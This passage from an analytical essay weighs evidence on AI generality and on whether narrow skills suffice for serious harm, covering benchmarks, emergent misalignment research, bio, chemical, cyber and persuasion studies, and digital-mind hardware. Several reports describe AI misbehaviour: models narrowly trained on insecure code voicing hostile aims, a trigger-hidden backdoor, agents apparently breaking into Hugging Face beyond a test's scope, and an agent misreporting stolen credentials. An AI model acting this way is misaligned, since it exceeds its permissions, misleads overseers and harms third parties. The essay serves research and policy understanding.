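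The foundation tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to practise for. The scored games are private, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the 25 public ones. Hand-built help also failed to transfer in the foundation's early trials. A harness that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Outsiders can't inspect Astra's training, so practice on similar games may explain part of its score. That practice would be much broader than A3C's, though, since it would have to prepare a model for rules that its designers hadn't seen.

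ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike a company or a laboratory, ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

### Hard mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 unpublished, research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can grade. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the test, reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in one run. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a version that Epoch had corrected in June and cut to 43 problems, so its score isn't strictly comparable with GPT-5.4 Pro's.

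OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, so its models may have learned the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence against this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch had held back. The difference is not statistically significant with so few problems, but memorisation would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see.

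Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath therefore shows real generalisation to new problems, but in mathematics, the field that best suits the training method. Mathematics has a vast literature and answers that a program can check. The score provides little evidence of how well Astra would generalise in a field that lacks either.

### Longer tasks and unanswered research questions

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

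$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the model succeeds half the time. The horizon refers to human working time, and the model itself may finish much faster.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The horizon for 80% success was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If the 50% horizon is taken as 16 hours, $\beta$ is about 0.84, and the same curve puts the horizon for 99% success at about four minutes. This extrapolation is rough, since a handful of faulty tasks would distort it, but it illustrates how slowly reliability improves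 as tasks get shorter.

This is evidence of unreliability more than narrowness. A model that fails a fifth of three-hour tasks may have different weaknesses from a person's and still be able to generalise. Unreliability still matters for risk, because a long plan carried out without help can fail at any step.

A more direct test gives AI agents research questions whose answers they can't look up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each one. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors, who graded the work, rejected both results. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6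 Sol had much the same outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge an approach unlike their own too harshly. Both models are also no longer at the frontier. However, newer results point to the same weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, presents METR's latest evaluation, published in November 2026, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model cited literature that was only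 superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that these weaknesses undermine the headline trends. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, so they leave out much of what makes real work messy. He points to OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

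METR investigated Anthropic and estimated from internal data that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also estimated that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Readers can't fully check the speedup estimate, since the published report leaves out some of the findings behind it. The estimate is still compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because much of AI research is engineering, and agents that can do only the engineering may speed it up a great deal while people choose the questions.

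### When narrow training has broad effects

All of this concerns whether skill carries over from one task to another. Attitudes and habits can carry over too, including ones the trainers never meant to teach.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed hostile aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.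 On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, about 6% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned.

A control model trained on secure code showed almost no change, so further training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The effect also nearly disappeared when the flawed code stayed the same but the user asked for insecure examples for a computer security class, so it apparently depended on the deception of an unsuspecting user. Another model, trained to go along with harmful requests, complied with them far more often than the insecure-code model did, yet rarely volunteered hostile views. When the flawed code in the training data appeared only after a trigger phrase, the model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so ordinary testing could miss the fault.

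Later work has tried to explain why the effect spreads, and why it spreads unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow training. The training shifted this activity in overlapping directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions, which suggests that the same internal change affects both. The models' activity on the test questions before narrow training also partly predicted which questions would get worse answers afterward. Changing the training schedule did not help much. Zhang and colleagues found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task just as well and behaved better elsewhere.

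A general-purpose model uses the same weights for everything, so training it on one task does not turn it into a narrow system. A developer who adapts such a model to a single job could also change how it acts in unrelated conversations, and might not think to test them. This could not happen to AlphaZero's chess network, which had no other behaviour to alter.

### Do the words "narrow" and "general" still divide AI systems?

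There is a good case that the general-purpose models of 2026 still show this gap. A chess network can only output chess moves, but nobody could list in advance everything that Astra might output, as it finished games that its makers had never seen. The owner of a narrow system can therefore control the risk largely by controlling the task, whereas the developer of a general one has to look for dangerous abilities in many fields and will probably overlook some. The performance of Fable 5.2 on robots suggests that specialised systems may also lose some of their advantage over general ones in their own fields.

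Others find the two words too crude. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that the researcher Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" after asking it to do jobs as different as hacking some hardware and starting a profitable business. A model's ranking can also vary widely between tests. The Italian site noze, in *GPT-6 Astra*, observed that OpenAI's tables put the model first on ARC-AGI-3 and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Astra's score on a hacking benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

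The ARC Prize Foundation went further and rejected the word "jagged". It said language models were still bound to training on particular tasks, although they now trained on chains of reasoning about those tasks. In this view, a frontier model is an enormous collection of narrow skills. The foundation wrote this when the best score on its own test was half a percent, and Astra's later results make the view harder to defend.

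A frontier model is "general" in the sense that it will attempt almost any task a person can describe and can learn some unfamiliar ones quickly, but the label is a poor guide to how well it will do. To judge the danger, we need to know which of its skills are far ahead of the rest and what a person working with it could add. For example, an agent that can't choose a worthwhile research question can still do months of skilled engineering for someone who already has a goal in mind.

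## Can superhuman skill at a few tasks be enough for serious harm?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that we should worry about AI before it can do everything a human can, because AIs "only need a few specific capabilities to cause catastrophe". An AI that could hack computer systems or create biological weapons would be a grave threat even if it couldn't do everyday tasks such as ironing a shirt.

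The argument applies both to misuse, in which a person supplies the aim, and to systems that cause harm by themselves. Misuse requires a much less capable system, because the person can choose the target, notice when something has gone wrong and do whatever the system does badly. Stuxnet, a computer worm with no aims or understanding of its own, was able to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges because its makers supplied both.

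An AI that acts on its own has to get past every obstacle itself, including people who try to switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the problem of "rogue AIs" as controlling agents far more intelligent than humans, so even they assume superior intelligence here. They add that an AI could do damage without seeking power, such as by pursuing a badly specified goal. Serious incidents of this kind don't require superintelligence, since OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test that did not call for such an attack. But most of the evidence that superhuman skill at a few tasks is enough for serious harm concerns misuse.

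### Which step is scarce?

The main objection is that skill at one task leaves the other steps to people, who can fail, lose their nerve or get caught. The usual reply is that AI may remove the scarcest step, the one that has stopped most would-be attackers so far. A little arithmetic shows when each side is right. Suppose an attack has $n$ steps and all of them must succeed. Its chance of success is

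$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ succeeds, given that the earlier ones did.

If a group has a 1% chance of designing a weapon, a 50% chance of making it and a 50% chance of using it before the police intervene, its attack has a 0.25% chance of success. An AI that raises the chance of completing the design to 90% raises the total to 22.5%, ninety times higher. If the group instead starts with a 50% chance of designing the weapon and a 1% chance of making it, the total is again 0.25%, but the same AI raises it to only 0.45%. However good the AI is at design, the total can't exceed the chance of completing the weakest remaining step.

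The numbers are invented, but in real attacks too, a superhuman skill adds a lot of danger if attackers were short of that skill and little if they were short of something else. What they are short of varies by domain.

### Chemistry: designs were never in short supply

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak about how others might misuse its technology. The company's software proposed molecules and scored them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. Urbina and colleagues, including researchers at the company, changed this penalty to a reward. Within hours the software had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). These molecules included a known nerve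 agent and new compounds with even worse predicted effects.

This is a very clear example of narrow superhuman skill. The software could propose and score more molecules in an afternoon than any chemist could, but it could do nothing else.

However, nobody made any of the molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a system, but not whether the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. Some probably aren't, because a search for the highest predicted score tends to find cases that the predictor gets wrong, much as the program that beat KataGo found positions that KataGo misjudged.

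Someone with an accurate prediction would still have most of the work to do. Margaret Kosal, a security researcher quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, says that making and safely handling a toxic chemical is hard even when its properties are well known, and harder when nobody has studied it. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) add that anyone able to do this work would find it easier to make a traditional chemical weapon than a new one. One of the people making this argument had also worked with Urbina on the original exercise.

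The history of chemical terrorism suggests that attackers gain little from having more toxic molecules to choose from. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent known for decades, on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues count 13 people killed and 5,800 seriously injured. The cult already had plenty of toxic molecules to choose from, and 40,000 more would not have made the attack deadlier. A government that wanted an unfamiliar agent might gain more from software that designs toxic molecules, but it could also hire chemists.

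General-purpose models may matter more because they can help with the later steps. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review, says that the need for specialised equipment, controlled ingredients and unwritten practical skill limits the risk for now, but that the models are progressively overcoming these barriers. A biology laboratory experiment tested how far the models had got by mid-2025.

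### Biology: a trial with real laboratory work

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens. They think AI assistants could increase that number by "orders of magnitude", and expect the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic to rise in proportion. AI models already outperform experts on tests of written biological knowledge, but the prediction depends on whether that knowledge enables beginners to do the lab work.

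*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this question. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. These versions of the models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

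Over eight weeks the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

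Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not know enough to spot these mistakes.

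With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed quite a large effect, so it doesn't show that the models made no difference. The ratio of the two success rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

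Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.3-fold benefit for the core sequence, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.35. The researchers added this model after planning the analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. No result in the trial resembles an increase by orders of magnitude.

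The trial can't show what newer models could do. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were well over a year behind the frontier at the end of 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants were also beginners, and some barely used the models. The same systems might help a trained biologist more, because a biologist knows what to ask and can discard bad answers. But in other ways the participants had it easier than a real attacker would. They were given a ready-made laboratory with a list of its materials, and they never had to join the tasks into one complete project. A real attacker would have to set up the laboratory and carry out the whole project while avoiding attention.

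### Cyber: nearly every step is on a computer

The main thing hackers lack is skilled labour, because breaking into a large organisation can take experts days or weeks. They need no laboratory or dangerous ingredients, so a model that can do the skilled work can carry out most of an attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), tested AI models' hacking skill on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

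A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system attack that no earlier model had completed. When an attack has many steps, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. If all 32 steps of the network attack were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a 30% success rate would require about 96% reliability per step, and a 60% rate would require about 98%.

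Unlike the drug software, Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, which probably helped it. The attack combines many kinds of work, and the model had to decide what to do next based on what it had learned. In this domain, "a few specific capabilities" is much broader than skill at a single task.

The simulated network was an easy target because AISI gave the model access to it, nobody was defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI has been building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

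#### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

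Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Human operators chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move to the next stage. If their working time limited how many operations they could run, the AI's help would let the same staff run five to ten times as many.

The AI sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for anyone to verify its account. But if the account is broadly right, a 2025 model with only adequate skills was already useful to a capable attacker. It didn't need to be superhuman, because it was fast and could work on many targets.

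Stolen documents are at most a serious harm on the scale used here, and nothing in the campaign comes close to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a related point from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. That is good evidence that releasing a model of this strength does not immediately bring disaster. It is weaker evidence about what would happen without the safeguards on public models, or if a government used such a model to cause damage rather than gather information.

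### Persuasion: better than experts, for a while

An AI that can't do a step itself might talk someone else into doing it. Persuasion could also do harm directly, through fraud or political manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The best performers in most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

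In the main experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted these ratings, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
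| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The coaching didn't improve the debaters' results by a statistically significant amount, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have said in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders reliably did better than the AI.

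The AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to match the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits, compared with about 12 with them. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and the accuracy of the claims mattered little.

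In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI's persuasion affected real behaviour, though the sums were very small.

Most of this effect later wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero.

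Even 1.9 points could matter in a close vote, if an AI could reach enough people. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so talking to a million voters would take a human team about 233,000 hours, or some 130 years of full-time work. An AI could hold many of these conversations at once. But it would be hard to find a million people willing to spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a stranger. The study paid its volunteers to take part, and better arguments won't reach people who never start a conversation. The experiments also used only text, which suits an AI but may not suit canvassers who usually talk to people at their doors.

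### Who gains most from one missing skill?

The protection that the remaining steps provide depends on who attempts them. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides potential misusers of chemistry software into ordinary people with no special knowledge, committed small groups with some equipment and expertise, and states that can hire specialists and work for years. It puts Aum Shinrikyo in the middle category.

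These small groups may gain the most in capability, because a plan can fail for lack of a single skill. An ordinary person lacks so many of the necessary skills that help with one isn't enough, as most of the novices in the biology trial found. A state usually has every skill already and gains mainly in speed and cost, as GTG-1002 apparently did. A small group may lack only one skill, and an AI that supplies it could give a plan that was bound to fail a chance of working.

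An AI can also reduce the number of accomplices a plotter needs. Each recruit might refuse, talk or go to the police, so a program that replaces five specialists removes five people who might have thwarted the plot. This weakens the objection that such plots still need humans, because some of the protection came from how many people had to take part. The objection still has force where the work is physical, because advice can't supply a controlled ingredient or replace hands-on training.

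Defenders can add steps that an attacker has to get past. Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 attackers and banned their accounts, which was possible because they were using its servers. Anthropic could not have cut off their access this way if they had been running a copy of the model's weights on their own machines.

This evidence strongly supports the few-capabilities argument for serious harm in the cyber domain, where the AI's skills cover most of the steps an attack requires. The support is weaker for catastrophic harm. Biology is the most plausible route to mass death among these domains, and the best experiment on it found at most a modest benefit from AI models that are now old. Whether any such harm could be permanent is a separate question.

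### Safety thresholds by domain

AI developers have largely accepted that a model's overall intelligence doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Their safety policies set thresholds for particular abilities, and a model can cross one while still being far below another.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models separately on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to improve AI itself. The framework covered severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" rating meant a model could make existing routes to such harm easier, and a "Critical" rating meant it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general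 goal.

Under this definition, a person needs to supply little more than the goal at the Critical level, which bears on the objection about remaining steps. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It restricted Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to selected users, and the public version refuses advanced requests. ARC Prize would not call the same model AGI. A system can therefore reach what its developer considers the highest danger level in one domain even when it is not settled that the system has general intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

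Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. A model may therefore give dangerous help to some users and little help to others, a difference that a single intelligence score would not show.

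These ratings are companies' judgments of what their own models could do, not measurements of harm. A model that falls short of every threshold might still combine moderate skills in hacking, persuasion and planning into an attack that no single rating covers, because companies rate each domain separately. Morris and colleagues point to the same gap in their warning about the order in which systems acquire skills.

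### AI as a factor that makes other risks worse

The cases so far involve an attacker who uses AI to do damage. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a less direct route to harm that needs neither an attacker nor a highly capable system. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "risk factor", which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our response to one, even though it may not destroy humanity's prospects itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

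In symbols, if $F$ is the risk factor and $X$ the catastrophe, the claim is that

$$P(X \mid F) > P(X \mid \text{not } F)$$

which can hold even if $F$ never causes $X$ without help from something else.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several such paths from AI that existed in 2022 or seemed close:

- Rivalry over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers, and AI-assisted cyberattacks could make a first strike more likely.
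- Social media algorithms that promote whatever holds people's attention could spread false beliefs about vaccines and erode trust in government, so that a future pandemic kills more people.
- The same algorithms could make it harder for voters and politicians to agree on what to do about climate change.
- Automated surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which counts as an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense even though people survive.

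The recommendation algorithms in these examples are narrow systems and are not superintelligent. If they make a nuclear war or a deadly pandemic even slightly more likely, AI already contributes to the most serious kind of risk.

The argument establishes less than it may seem to, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map possible causes and effects without estimating their size, and deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. AI algorithms can spread rumours about vaccines, but AI also helps researchers develop vaccines, and the net effect could go either way. Some of the causal paths also look very weak. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the world emits more than 100 million times as much in a year. The AI industry has grown enormously since then, yet its emissions would still be one contribution among many.

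If AI "poses" an existential risk by being a risk factor, so do many other things, including cheap air travel, which spreads disease, and ordinary partisan newspapers. This sense of the word is still useful to a government deciding what to regulate, provided someone can estimate how much changing the algorithms would reduce the danger. Nobody has made that estimate for most of these paths.

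## What does a mind gain by running on computers instead of neurons?

Another argument for worrying about AI short of superintelligence doesn't need a superhuman skill. It supposes a human-level AI and finds the danger in the machine that runs it. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI matches humans in quality of thought.
2. Its hardware gives it advantages that humans lack.
3. Those advantages convert into power.
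4. Its aims conflict with those of humans.

If all four are true, people face an opponent that is stronger than they are but no cleverer. The more familiar argument attributes an AI's strength to superior intelligence. According to a commentary on Sotala's 2012 survey, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AI superior to humans would probably be vastly more powerful than us and have goals that undermine ours, so doom would probably follow. The commentary adds that hostile goals would be no great worry in an AI whose abilities were no greater than other people's. But under the substrate argument, a mind can outdo ours in speed or numbers even if each of its thoughts is ordinary. The conflicting goals can also come from a human who sets such an AI to work against others.

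The second premise is the distinctive one. Sotala wrote in 2010 that greater-than-human intelligence is worrying mainly because people would find it hard to anticipate and control. He then looked for features other than intelligence that could have the same effect, and put hardware first. The same paper described copies of an AI working together in close coordination, and his survey two years later added the transfer of skills from one mind to another. Bostrom's 2014 list, which AI Impacts reprints, has five hardware advantages:

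| Feature | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the basic parts | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of internal signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second |
| Number of parts | Just under 100 billion neurons | As many as the owner can house and power |
| Storage | Four or five items in working memory, and perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory | Far more of both |
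| Reliability and lifespan | Tires within hours and decays after decades | Neither |

Bostrom lists five advantages that digital minds have as software: they are easy to edit and duplicate, and they can share one goal, exchange memories and add new mental modules, such as one specialised for programming.

### Keeping the mind and changing the hardware

Real AIs differ from people in architecture and in how they learned, as well as in hardware, so isolating what the hardware contributes takes a thought experiment. Suppose technicians scan an accountant's brain in enough detail to simulate it, then run the simulation on a computer. This "whole brain emulation", or upload, has the accountant's memories, habits and blind spots, so anything it can do that she can't must come from the change of hardware.

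Nobody has built a brain emulation. Sotala cites estimates of $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$ operations per second to run one in real time, a ten-million-fold range.

If the computer is just fast enough to run the emulation in real time, the emulation thinks exactly as fast as the accountant did, and on a slower computer it thinks more slowly. It thinks faster only if the hardware has capacity to spare. Even a small surplus is useful, as Sotala points out, because a mind that runs 10% faster does more than an extra month of thinking each year.

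### Why transistors don't set the speed of thought

By Bostrom's figures, the basic parts of a computer run ten million times faster than neurons, and MIRI uses the same ratio. If thinking sped up by the same factor, a human-level AI would do a year's worth of human thinking in about three seconds.

Comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons doesn't show how much faster a computer would think, because a transistor's flip and a neuron's spike are different amounts of work. The brain also makes up for its slow parts by using many at once. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, so nearly all the work in a quick thought happens in parallel. A computer that imitates the thought has to do all of that work too.

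*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more careful version of the comparison. It allows a thousand sequential transistor operations for each neural spike and still concludes that a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Those operations account only for the information that a spike passes on. How much computing it takes to determine whether a neuron fires is not settled, although the writers would be surprised if it took well over a thousand more sequential steps.

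This is a reasonable argument about what physics permits, and it is presented as one. It doesn't cover how much hardware the fast mind would need. According to an introductory article on AISafety.info, a computer can do the same computation in a millionth of the time if it applies a million times the computing power per second. Running a mind 10,000 times faster than real time takes at least 10,000 times the hardware needed to run it in real time.

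The ratio is much smaller for existing models. People speak at about 150 words a minute. Commercial services have typically delivered text from large models at about 50 to 100 tokens a second, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word. At 60 tokens a second, a model writes 2,700 words a minute, or 18 times the speed of speech. People compose written arguments more slowly than they talk. The elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments wrote about 36 words a minute, so a model writing 2,700 is 75 times as fast. But a model that first writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning at that speed takes nearly a minute and a half to begin its answer.

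The rate is far below the switching speed of the transistors because the chips must also read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stores each in one byte and uses all of them for every token. It runs on eight chips, each of which can read 4 trillion bytes a second from memory. Fetching the weights once takes 1/32 of a second, so a single instance that produces one token per fetch can't exceed 32 tokens a second, however fast the transistors switch. (Many real models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises this limit.) But the chips can use one fetch to produce the next token in a hundred different conversations. Present hardware therefore makes it much cheaper to run many instances at moderate speed than one instance at very high speed.

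Even a modest lead in speed can decide a contest. The AI that out-argued the debaters did no better than the coached ones when it had to match their pace and length. This is probably the best experimental support for the second premise, because the restriction reduced the model's speed and volume but not its intelligence.

### What a thousand processors can and can't do

An owner who buys more processors won't necessarily get an AI that thinks faster. In his 2010 paper, Sotala imagined researchers learning enough from a simulated brain to replace it with more efficient algorithms. The AI might then think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds, a speed-up of roughly 100 million times. That figure assumes that all the spare computing power can be turned into speed. Sotala himself pointed out that this is difficult because computers have been gaining power mostly by doing more things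 at once.

Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction $f$ of a job can be split among $n$ processors and the rest has to happen in order, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If a job takes 100 hours on one processor and 95 of those hours can be split among many processors, a thousand processors would finish that part in about six minutes. The other five hours would remain, so the whole job would take 5.095 hours, a speed-up of about 20 times. A million processors would save only about six more minutes.

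| Share of the job that can be split | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

The computer scientist John Gustafson replied, in an argument Sotala repeats, that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems, and that the part of the work that can be split grows the most. Suppose that a thousand processors spend 5% of their time on the serial part of a large job and 95% on the rest. One processor would need about 950 times as long to do the same job. Gustafson's calculation applies when someone wants a more thorough answer in the same time. Amdahl's is still right for someone who wants one fixed answer sooner.

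A more thorough mind could follow more trains of thought at once or take more into account in a decision. Sotala thinks parallel hardware could act like a larger working memory and make a mind more intelligent in general. The brain's design gives this some support, because a brain made of slow parts can be intelligent only if much of intelligence can run in parallel. He also cites correlations between brain size and intelligence among people and across species. But size is far from sufficient, since a sperm whale's brain is five times as large as ours by Bostrom's figures.

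Adding memory chips to the computer wouldn't automatically let the emulated accountant keep more things in mind, because her brain's design sets that limit. Someone would have to rewire her, and the experiment would then change the mind as well as the hardware. Language models do have a large store for the text they are processing, but they depend on the surrounding software to manage it well, as the effect of the harness on ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

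Groups of humans can also think in parallel. The researcher Joscha Bach argued that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to the power of organisations without changing its nature. Sotala answers that hiring gives an organisation more parallel capacity but no more serial speed, and that large organisations lose efficiency and suffer from factions. This narrows the second premise, because a firm with a thousand employees already has the kind of parallel capacity that a thousand processors give an AI, but no firm can make one employee think twenty times faster.

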